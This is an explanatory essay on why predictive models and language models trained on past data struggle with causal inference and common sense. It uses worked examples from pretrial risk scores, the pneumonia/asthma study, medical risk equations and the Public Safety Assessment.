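# AI that learns from past data: its limits in common sense and causal inference, and its use in law, hiring, insurance and health care

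## The argument and the systems it is about

Courts, employers, insurers and hospitals use computer programs to help decide who goes free before trial, who gets an interview, what a policy costs and which patient gets extra care. Many of these programs work from records of earlier cases. Over the past decade, some computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have argued that such programs can only find patterns in past cases. They argue that the programs have no common sense and cannot tell causes from coincidences, and that people should therefore not leave these decisions to them.

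Most of these critics first made their case before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They usually use "AI" to mean a program that scores or classifies, but many readers now take the word to mean a program that converses, writes and reasons in sentences. The two kinds of program work differently enough that an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### Predictive models

A predictive model is a program fitted to past records that outputs a score or a probability for a new case. Suppose a county has records on 1,000 defendants whom judges released before trial. Each record gives the defendant's age, whether they had an earlier arrest, and whether the police arrested them again within a year. The first two are the inputs, X, and the third is the outcome, Y.

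| Group (X) | Defendants | With a new arrest (Y) | Estimate of P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, earlier arrest | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 25 or over, earlier arrest | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Under 25, no earlier arrest | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 25 or over, no earlier arrest | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The last column is the model. P(Y | X) means "the probability of Y given X", and fitting the model here only requires counting. When a 22-year-old with an earlier arrest comes before the court, the program outputs 50%.

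With forty inputs instead of two, most combinations would contain one person or nobody, and counting would fail, so developers fit a formula instead. The computer starts with arbitrary weights on the inputs, compares the formula's output with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights until the errors stop shrinking. A neural network may have millions of weights, but its output is still an estimate of P(Y | X). For this reason Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, puts deep learning on the same level as textbook curve-fitting in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

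To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a cut-off. If the court detains everyone who scores 40% or more, it detains only the top group. Applied to the old records, that rule would have locked up 200 people, 100 of whom had no new arrest, and released 140 people who were arrested again. A cut-off of 25% would have locked up 400 people, 240 of them with no new arrest, and released 80 who were arrested again. The records can't settle which cut-off is better, because that depends on how much harm one sees in a needless detention and how much in a crime that detention would have prevented.

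Three statistical terms often come up in arguments about such models. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a population, here 240 in 1,000, or 24%. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 new defendants scored at 30% should have a new arrest. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest was scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table above has an AUC of about 0.72. A model that gave every defendant 24% would be perfectly calibrated on these records but have an AUC of 0.5, so neither measure can replace the other.

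The 50% is a fact about 200 people whose cases are over. Raicu and Xiang (2019) write in *To Deploy AI Wisely, We Need to Understand Its Limitations* that predictive algorithms are not oracles and estimate how likely an event is from the times it happened before. Suppose the county opens a drug clinic and arrests fall. The program will keep printing 50% until someone collects new outcomes and refits it. Each outcome takes a year to observe, so the correction comes at least a year late.

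The records also contain only what somebody chose to write down. The table has no column for a new job or a sick child. Its outcome column holds arrests, which the county uses as a proxy for crimes. A proxy is a recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of what the decision-maker cares about. Raicu and Xiang argue more generally that people bring their biases into AI when they choose which data to collect, how to label them and what the system should aim at.

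### Language models

A language model also starts from past data, in the form of text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of books, articles, web pages and computer code. They then train it to answer questions and carry out work, using sample answers, ratings of its own answers and tasks with results that a computer can check. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers.

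The argument depends on what the text contains. The county's table records arrests but not why they happened. A library contains many explanations of causes, including medical papers on how a drug causes a rash, judgments on why one driver and not the other caused a crash, and manuals for finding a fault in an engine.

Pearl had argued that no system could answer causal questions from observational data alone. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had to reconsider because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle in which two riflemen shoot on a captain's signal and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that he would not, because the second rifleman's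 shot was enough to kill him. Pearl added that a deep-learning system trained on data from actual firing squads could not even understand the question.

Pearl did not conclude that such systems reason about causes as people do. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He still held a version of this view in January 2026, when the podcaster Sam Harris asked him about language models in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He said that they summarize accounts of the world that people have written and do not discover such accounts from data. In his hospital example, the model is mostly given the doctors' interpretation of the treatment records, and the doctors already had a picture of the disease.

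A predictive model takes only the columns of data it was built for, while a language model can take the whole case file, including a probation officer's note that the defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital. Whether the language model gives that note the right weight has to be tested.

Some products blur the line between generating text and predicting outcomes. If an employer asks a language model to score job applications from 1 to 10, the score is a forecast, whatever kind of program produced it. In Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the two by task. People can write text, he says, and software can do it faster. Predicting the future is hard, and he saw no improvement in AI's ability to do it, only "fundamental limitations".

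### Kinds of inference, and common sense

Part of the debate uses terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three ways of drawing a conclusion, all of which can occur in the same courthouse.

Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. If every missed hearing leads to a warrant, and Lee missed a hearing, there will be a warrant for Lee. Induction generalizes from observed cases. Half of 200 similar defendants were arrested again, so about half of the next 200 will be. Abduction infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Lee attended every hearing for three years and then missed three in a month, so perhaps Lee is ill, or has moved and never got the letters. The hypothesis may be wrong, but it gives the clerk a reason to call. In *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021), William Hasselberger matches the first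 two to generations of AI: programs with hand-written rules used deduction, and machine learning uses induction.

Common sense here means the everyday knowledge that people apply without being told, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Applying this knowledge matters as much as having it. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. They criticize AI research for collecting facts for decades while neglecting when and how a system should use them. Hasselberger gives the example of a coffee mug. He could list facts about it endlessly (it breaks if it falls from the window, it cannot be sad, it played no part in the French Revolution), but when a gust of wind lifts the papers on his desk, the only fact that matters is that a mug can hold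 them down.

In causal inference, an intervention sets something by acting on it, as when a judge orders detention. Pearl writes this as do(X) to distinguish it from observing X. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to the same case if something had been different.

### The argument, step by step

The critics differ in emphasis, but their case fits into four premises and a conclusion:

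1. Models fit regularities in past data.
2. Sensitive decisions often turn on facts that nobody recorded, on what an action will cause, or on cases unlike past ones.
3. Handling these takes common sense, causal inference and the forming of hypotheses.
4. Models lack these abilities.
5. So models should not make such decisions.

*AI and Domain Knowledge* (Eldred 2019), a briefing from a Berkeley research group on the international economy, contains both premise 1 and premise 2. Eldred writes that machine learning picks the output that best matches the input/output pairs in its training data, so it works reliably only where the range of possible cases is narrow enough for the data to cover and new kinds of case are rare. He says social and economic life rarely meets these conditions. Pearl gives a legal example of premise 2. When a civil court asks whether the defendant caused an injury, it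 is asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's act, and nobody observed what would have happened without that act.

The conclusion comes in stronger and weaker forms. Brachman and Levesque hold that no system that purports to be autonomous should go into use unless it has common sense, which would still allow systems that only advise. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coin "predictive optimization" for decision-making algorithms built to maximize predictive accuracy. They find that the same flaws recur across its uses, and would treat any application as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids them. Raicu and Xiang ask only that people learn where the tools work and keep human experts at hand, because software that finds correlations cannot tell a stereotype from a valid inference.

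None of these versions of the conclusion, strong or weak, follows from the four premises alone. Each also needs an assumption about who would decide instead of the model. A judge, recruiter or doctor has common sense and can reason about causes, but may use both badly, or be tired or prejudiced, so the strength of the case against the model depends on how it compares with that person.

### Who has argued it

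Pearl's version of the argument is mathematical. In his 2018 paper, he sorts questions into three levels (what occurs together, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened otherwise) and argues that data from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one, no matter how much data there is. He writes about the limits of machine learning and proposes no rule for courts or clinics, though one of his sample questions is whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination.

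The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis base their argument on the lack of common sense in AI that learns from past data. They had surveyed the problem for specialists in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, and presented it to the public in a New York Times article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019). They wrote that systems that detect statistical patterns lack the concepts of time, space and causality. Such a system can learn to label photographs of Siamese cats and of the baseball player Derek Jeter, but it cannot work out that a picture with two Siamese cats is unremarkable and a picture with two Derek Jeters is a fake. They argued that people should either build machines with a richer conceptual understanding or keep the present kind and "greatly restrict what the machines are allowed to do".

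Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, set the most demanding standard. *Reckoning and Judgment* separates reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which he defines as dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. His Scientific American essay, *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, explains what judgment requires. If his eyes reported that his coffee cup had just leaped into the air, he would not believe them. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, because he expects his perceptions to fit a world in which cups do not leap. He argues that a system with judgment must care about getting that world right and have something at stake in it. He does not think a causal model is enough, so a machine could meet Pearl's standard and still lack judgment in Smith's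 sense. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* connects this argument to practice by quoting the fear that people "will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment".

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, bases the argument of his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* on abduction. A review for the Independent Institute summarizes the argument as two premises, that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program it. Larson applies the argument even to software designed to compute causes. He told TechTalks, in *Abductive inference*, that Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities, are still induction. Hasselberger, who is more concerned than Larson about courtrooms and hospitals, wrote in a review of the book that the transfer of authority to narrow systems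 without common sense is the more pressing danger.

All these versions depend mainly on premise 4, which makes a different claim about each kind of system. For a predictive model, we can check it by looking at what the program computes. The county's table consists of four percentages, so it contains no hypothesis about Lee and no estimate of what detention would do to him. For a language model, the premise is a claim about performance, which only tests can settle, and their results go out of date. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, from around the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis granted that newer models no longer made the particular mistakes they had found in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. But they argued that new mistakes appeared as fast as developers fixed the old ones, and predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well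 until AI made major progress in common sense.

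## Why predicting an outcome differs from knowing what causes it

In the county's table, a defendant under 25 with an earlier arrest has a 50% chance of a new arrest. The judge can detain him, release him under supervision or let him go home. To choose well, she needs to know how much each option would change that chance, which the table does not show. Adding more records of the same kind would not provide this information, and Pearl's three levels of questions help to explain why.

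### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an everyday question for each level:

| Level | Notation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(Y \| X) | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(Y \| do(X)) | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
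| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(Y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The last expression means the probability of an outcome if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

Their dice game shows the difference between the first two levels. Someone rolls two dice and writes down the sum. If an accurate record has a sum of 2, both dice came up 1, so the difference between them is 0. If the person instead writes down 2 whatever the dice show, writing it doesn't affect the dice, and the difference is 0 only when they happen to match, which is one time in six. So P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

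A predictive model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X, even when one of those inputs is a treatment. A user can switch that input from "yes" to "no", but the new score only describes people who happened to go without the treatment. For example, researchers in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to build the PREDICT equations, which estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies them to a woman who smokes and takes medication for her blood pressure. Her estimated risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% when only the medication input is changed to "no". This doesn't mean she should stop taking it. Many people in the data probably took the medication because of earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out and which themselves raise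 the risk. A factor like this, which influences both the action and the outcome, is called a confounder.

### What the records leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, a precise version of Pearl's claim about the limits of lower-level data. In almost every system of causes and effects, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions on the next level open. Here, "almost every" means that a system drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

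In one of their examples, a hospital treats half its patients with a drug. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, but a hospital with the following four groups of patients, all the same size, would have the same records.

| With the drug | Without the drug | What the hospital did |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | Gave the drug |
| Recovers | Recovers | Withheld it |
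| Recovers | Does not recover | Withheld it |
| Does not recover | Does not recover | Gave the drug |

In this hospital, the drug would save a quarter of all patients, but those patients never get it. If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 75% would recover, compared with 50% if the drug does nothing. Adding a million more records would not change the proportions in the data.

A randomized trial, which assigns the drug by chance, would tell the two situations apart, but it can still leave third-level questions open. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial survive. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, he would have died anyway in the first case, while in the second the drug killed him. A court deciding his family's claim would need to know which case is true, but the trial's survival rates are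 the same in both.

Researchers can often draw causal conclusions from observational data if they add assumptions about how the data arose, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that nobody can. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes these assumptions as ruling out some of the causal systems that would otherwise fit the data, often based on expert knowledge. The practical question is then where the assumptions come from and whether they are true.

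### A drug that looks harmful

In an invented example of how such an assumption works, a hospital has records on 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones. Its doctors gave a drug to 800 of the severely ill patients and 200 of the mildly ill ones.

| | Got the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
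| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Within each group, treated patients died less often than untreated patients. But in the bottom row, which gives the totals, 25% of treated patients died, compared with only 16% of the others. The drug looks dangerous in the totals because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already in danger, so severity is a confounder.

The adjustment formula corrects for this:

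P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Here z is severity. For each level of severity, one takes the death rate under the chosen treatment and weights it by the share of all patients at that level. Half of the 2,000 patients are severe, so both weights are 0.5:

- everyone gets the drug: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 17.5%
- nobody gets the drug: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 25%

The drug lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points. About 350 patients would have died if all of them had taken it, and 500 if none had. In the records, 410 died.

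The raw figure of 25% for treated patients combines the same two death rates with different weights (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), because 80% of the patients who got the drug had severe cases. It is the right figure for some purposes, such as predicting how many treated patients will die next year if doctors keep prescribing as before.

The adjustment works only under certain conditions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), sets out the usual ones. First, within each level of z, who gets the treatment must be as good as random, so no unrecorded confounder may remain. The paper gives the example of a judge swayed by a defendant's demeanor, which appears in no database. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of getting each treatment, a condition called overlap. Third, one person's treatment must not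 affect another person's outcome.

We also can't tell from the numbers alone which factors to adjust for. Suppose doctors had chosen whom to treat at random, and the severity column recorded patients' condition a week after treatment began. The table would be the same, but now the drug would be making people severely ill, and the raw comparison of 25% with 16% would correctly show that it was killing patients. We can't tell which reading is right without knowing when and how the hospital recorded severity.

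Mistaking a prediction for a cause nearly affected policy during the covid-19 pandemic. A model fitted to records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom predicted a lower risk of dying from covid-19 for current smokers than for non-smokers. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it probably hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers who built the model had warned against interpreting its results as causal. Policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield people at high risk.

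Confounding can also make a bad treatment look good. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug with a survival rate of 74% among patients who took it and 32% among those who did not. Only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors had mostly given it to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and those were the people it helped. It would have saved only about 2% of the patients who died untreated. A program that learned from these records to recommend the drug to everyone would do great harm, because the doctors had been right to give it selectively.

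### The pneumonia study

The best-known real case comes from a mid-1990s project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells and reanalyzes. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care costs less and is safer for people who do not need a hospital bed. Neural networks predicted best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs.

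The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This made no medical sense, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to admit, it could have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

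The explanation rests on the judgment of the project's doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said that the pattern was probably real and that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Nobody could tell from the rule how much of the benefit came from early arrival and how much from intensive care.

The project used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to repair the neural networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned other misleading patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive care and therefore appear to be at low risk.

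In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. Their new model gives each of 46 facts about a patient its own graph of risk, adds a few graphs for pairs of facts, and sums the results. Doctors can inspect and redraw every graph. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and it too gave lower risks to patients with asthma. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, which the original project had not noticed.

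Checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Asthmatic patients did die less often, so the model would have been right about new asthmatic patients from the same hospitals. It estimated what van Geloven and colleagues call risk "under current care", but its planned use required an estimate of a patient's risk if the hospital sent them home.

If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, even a better analysis of the same records could not show how likely these patients were to die without it. The adjustment formula needs the death rate among asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care, which is the number of deaths in that group divided by the size of the group, or zero divided by zero. A researcher could assume a rate of 5% or 50%, and either would fit every record. Adding more patients would not help, because those with asthma would also go to intensive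 care. This problem, called a failure of overlap, affects a neural network as much as a table of counts.

Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatic patients "usually" went to intensive care, so some may not have. But doctors probably made those exceptions for patients who looked well, so the death rate among them would understate the risk to the rest without intensive care. An analyst could instead assume that intensive care benefits people with asthma as much as it benefits other patients, but the answer would depend on that assumption. A trial that sent asthmatic patients home at random would settle the question, but no ethics committee should allow it.

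The researchers could repair the model by deleting asthma from the inputs, retraining it without asthmatic patients, or changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive. Each repair relies on the doctors' knowledge that asthma is dangerous, and none yields an estimate of how dangerous it is. A language model might supply that knowledge from medical texts.

Developers still build models on records that lack the cases they need. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used data only from patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 gave their main aim as helping doctors decide whether to put a new patient on it. That decision depends on what would happen to the patient without the machine.

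### When the decision changes the outcome

In the pneumonia records, past decisions had already affected who lived and who died. Using a model leads to new decisions, which change outcomes again. Liu and colleagues therefore treat introducing a predictive model as an intervention, and argue that developers should judge it by its effects on people.

An institution can choose to help the people who are at highest risk if it does nothing, or the people for whom its help makes the most difference. Suppose a support program cuts missed court hearings from 60% to 58% among high-risk defendants and from 30% to 15% among medium-risk ones. An institution that used a perfectly accurate risk score to choose would help the high-risk group, preventing 2 missed hearings per 100 people, when it could have prevented 15 per 100 in the medium-risk group.

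Liu and colleagues describe two real cases. Cook County, which includes Chicago, once used risk scores to recommend which defendants to release under electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues' estimates suggest that monitoring reduced missed hearings somewhat more for riskier defendants, but that its effect differed considerably by race, so risk alone was a poor guide to for whom it worked. They add that these estimates are too limited to set policy. The other case is a program that required unemployed people to attend employment and training services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues improved the predictions and found that they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

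There are still reasons to choose by risk. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a society may want to put the worst-off first even when someone else would gain more, and risk is easier to estimate than an effect. But an institution should be able to defend that choice on moral or practical grounds, because an accurate score does not justify it.

Using a model to make decisions can harm patients and still improve the model's measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It keeps the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients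 have each kind of tumor, and that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. When the center stops treating the fast-growing tumors, survival in that group falls to 20%. Survival in the other group, which the treatment did not help, stays at 60%. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would consider the change a success.

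Monitoring calibration instead can also mislead. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it has had no effect on their outcomes. If a model predicts heart attacks and doctors respond with effective treatment, fewer patients will have heart attacks than it predicted, and its calibration will get worse because it was useful.

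Developers can build models that predict a patient's outcome under each available option, which van Geloven and colleagues call "predictions under interventions". Building them requires trial data or the kind of assumptions described above. The models in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) use estimates of treatment effects as inputs, so they can be only as accurate as those estimates. The most direct way to check a tool is to test it in a randomized trial. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no benefit.

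### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions require a prediction but no knowledge of causes. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people making decisions about rain. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so he needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She needs only a forecast, because her umbrella has no effect on the weather.

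They put the difference into a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of changing the decision slightly is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision at a given level of the outcome, Y. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is how much the decision changes Y, multiplied by how much Y matters, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, while the first term is zero for the rain dance because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings.

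Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has suffered for nothing. They took records from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, on 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010. They fitted a model to about two-thirds of the records, using 3,305 variables from before the operation, and tested it on the rest. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of all the patients died, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving those high-risk patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, or nearly four for each futile operation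 avoided.

Even this example needed some causal assumptions, which Kleinberg and colleagues state. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also had to consider whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from a new joint. They found no sign of this in records of earlier treatment for joint pain, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

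They argue more broadly that such decisions are common, and give bail, lending, inspections and the choice of teachers as examples. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) strengthened the case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They estimated the returns on prediction tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each brought large benefits at no net cost to the government. They called for more development and careful evaluation, but did not recommend wide use.

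A sensitive decision is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella if acting on the prediction does not change the predicted outcome, or changes it in a known way.

| Decision | Predicted outcome | Does the decision change it? | What the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to replace a joint | Death 1 to 12 months later | Very little, by assumption | Mostly a forecast |
| What to charge for storm insurance | Storm damage | The price does not | A forecast, and how customers respond to prices |
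| Whether to detain a defendant | Missed hearing or new crime before trial | Yes, detention prevents almost all of it | The risk if released |
| Whom to hire | Performance in the job | Only people who are hired have any | A forecast that also holds for people whom the employer used to reject |
| Whether to supervise a released defendant | Missed hearing or new crime before trial | Yes, by an unknown amount | The effect of supervision |
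| Whether to send a pneumonia patient home | Death | Yes, by an unknown amount | The risk at home |

Pretrial detention is the most disputed case. A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing and has little opportunity to commit a crime, so the court already knows most of detention's effect on the predicted outcome. It needs only to estimate what the defendant would do if released, which makes bail look like a prediction problem. The estimate is difficult because the records show what happened only to defendants whom judges released. If judges detained people for good reasons that nobody wrote down, comparing them with released defendants who look the same on paper will make them seem safer than they are. Banks have the same difficulty with applicants they turned down for loans. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that the value of a bail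 algorithm depends on a fair estimate of what would have happened under other decisions.

The prediction also covers only a defendant's behavior before trial. Liu and colleagues cite research arguing that contact with the criminal justice system can itself lead to more crime. If a defendant loses his job because he was detained and later steals, the theft is an effect of the decision that the prediction leaves out. A court that counts such effects needs causal knowledge.

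Prediction is also enough when an institution has an action that improves the outcome for everyone who gets it. Liu and colleagues call this a "sufficient action". A text message reminding people of their court date might qualify, and a court could reasonably send it to those most likely to forget. Electronic monitoring probably does not qualify, because it gives people new conditions to violate.

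Many US health systems and insurers predict what each patient will cost next year. The forecast is all they need to set a budget. If they also use it to choose patients for extra care, they need to know which patients that care would help.

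## Changed conditions and unusual cases

Even when an institution needs only a forecast, the forecast must hold for future cases. Suppose a health system sets its budget using a model trained on last year's records, and then a new drug doubles the cost of treating a common disease. The managers will have read about the drug, but the model has no input for it.

Until someone refits the model, it returns a number for anyone whose data includes the columns it uses. The county's table gives 10% to an 85-year-old man who has no arrest record and is in a coma, because he belongs in the row for people aged 25 or over with no earlier arrest.

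People who call such models inflexible may mean that the models don't adjust when conditions change for everyone, or that they don't adjust for a person who is an exception to a pattern that still holds for everyone else.

### How conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. The difference can be in the inputs, the base rate of the outcome, or the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

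Suppose the county's defendants become younger. The number under 25 with an earlier arrest rises from 200 to 400 in every 1,000, and the number aged 25 or over with no earlier arrest falls from 400 to 200. The overall rate of new arrests rises from 24% to 32%, but all four percentages in the table may still be right. A shift in the inputs does more damage when the old records contain hardly any cases like the new ones. For example, a formula fitted to adults will also score a 14-year-old, though no record supports the result.

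The base rate can change while true cases, and everyone else, look the same as before. Take a score that catches 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and apply it to 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 10 |
| True cases flagged | 70 | 7 |
| Other people flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Everyone flagged | 250 | 205 |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 28% | 3.4% |

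For a base rate b, the share in the last row is 0.7b / (0.7b + 0.2(1 − b)). It falls from 28% to 3.4% when the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, because the false alarms now come from 990 people and the hits from only 10. The score still separates the two groups as well as before. Flagged people are seven times as likely as unflagged people to be true cases at the 10% base rate (28% against 4%) and about nine times as likely at 1% (3.4% against 0.4%). But an official who had learned that a flag means a 28% risk would now overestimate the risk about eightfold.

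The link between inputs and outcome changes when the same kind of people start to behave differently or an institution starts to treat them differently. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* cites studies in which text-message reminders cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. A model fitted to records from before the reminders will predict too many missed hearings. If reminders help people who forget but not people who flee, it will also rank some defendants in the wrong order. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, calls such outputs "zombie predictions".

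If only the base rate has changed, an analyst can correct every score using just the new rate. If the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the analyst needs new outcome data to refit the model. Both corrections require someone to track outcomes, and courts often don't. Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of risk scores in Kentucky, asked The Appeal how many judges even know how often defendants in their own courts miss hearings.

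### One risk score in many places

The Public Safety Assessment is a score that many US courts use before trial. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released, and it flags people with an elevated risk of violent crime. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, wanted a single tool that would work everywhere and, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions.

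The Appeal compared what happened to released defendants with the highest ratings for violence:

| | New violent-crime arrests or charges | Share of all defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7% | not reported |
| Cook County, Illinois | about 1% | 84% |
| Kentucky | 3% | 69% |
| New Jersey (highest risk category) | 14% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues use this case as their example of distribution shift. They write that in some jurisdictions the base rate of violent re-offending is more than ten times lower than in the training data, so detention thresholds are badly miscalibrated and courts detain too many people. The Appeal's comparison covers only people with the flag, not all defendants. The article also describes a rate "more than 10 times lower", but its rounded figures of 7% and just under 1% establish only a sevenfold gap.

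Some of that gap may have other causes. The Cook County figures count criminal charges, while the training figures count arrests. Judges in Cook County also kept more than half of "high risk" defendants in jail until their cases ended, and those may have been the most dangerous ones. But detention is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Kentucky released a smaller share of its defendants and still recorded more violence among those flagged.

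The ranking held up better than the percentages. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) lists validation studies in New Jersey and in counties in New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas, all of which found that people with higher scores did worse before trial. In Cook County, too, about 1% of the flagged people who were released faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of the others. That ranking may be enough for a court deciding whom to supervise most closely. A judge considering jail needs to know the size of the risk, and about 99% of the flagged people released in Cook County faced no new violent charge.

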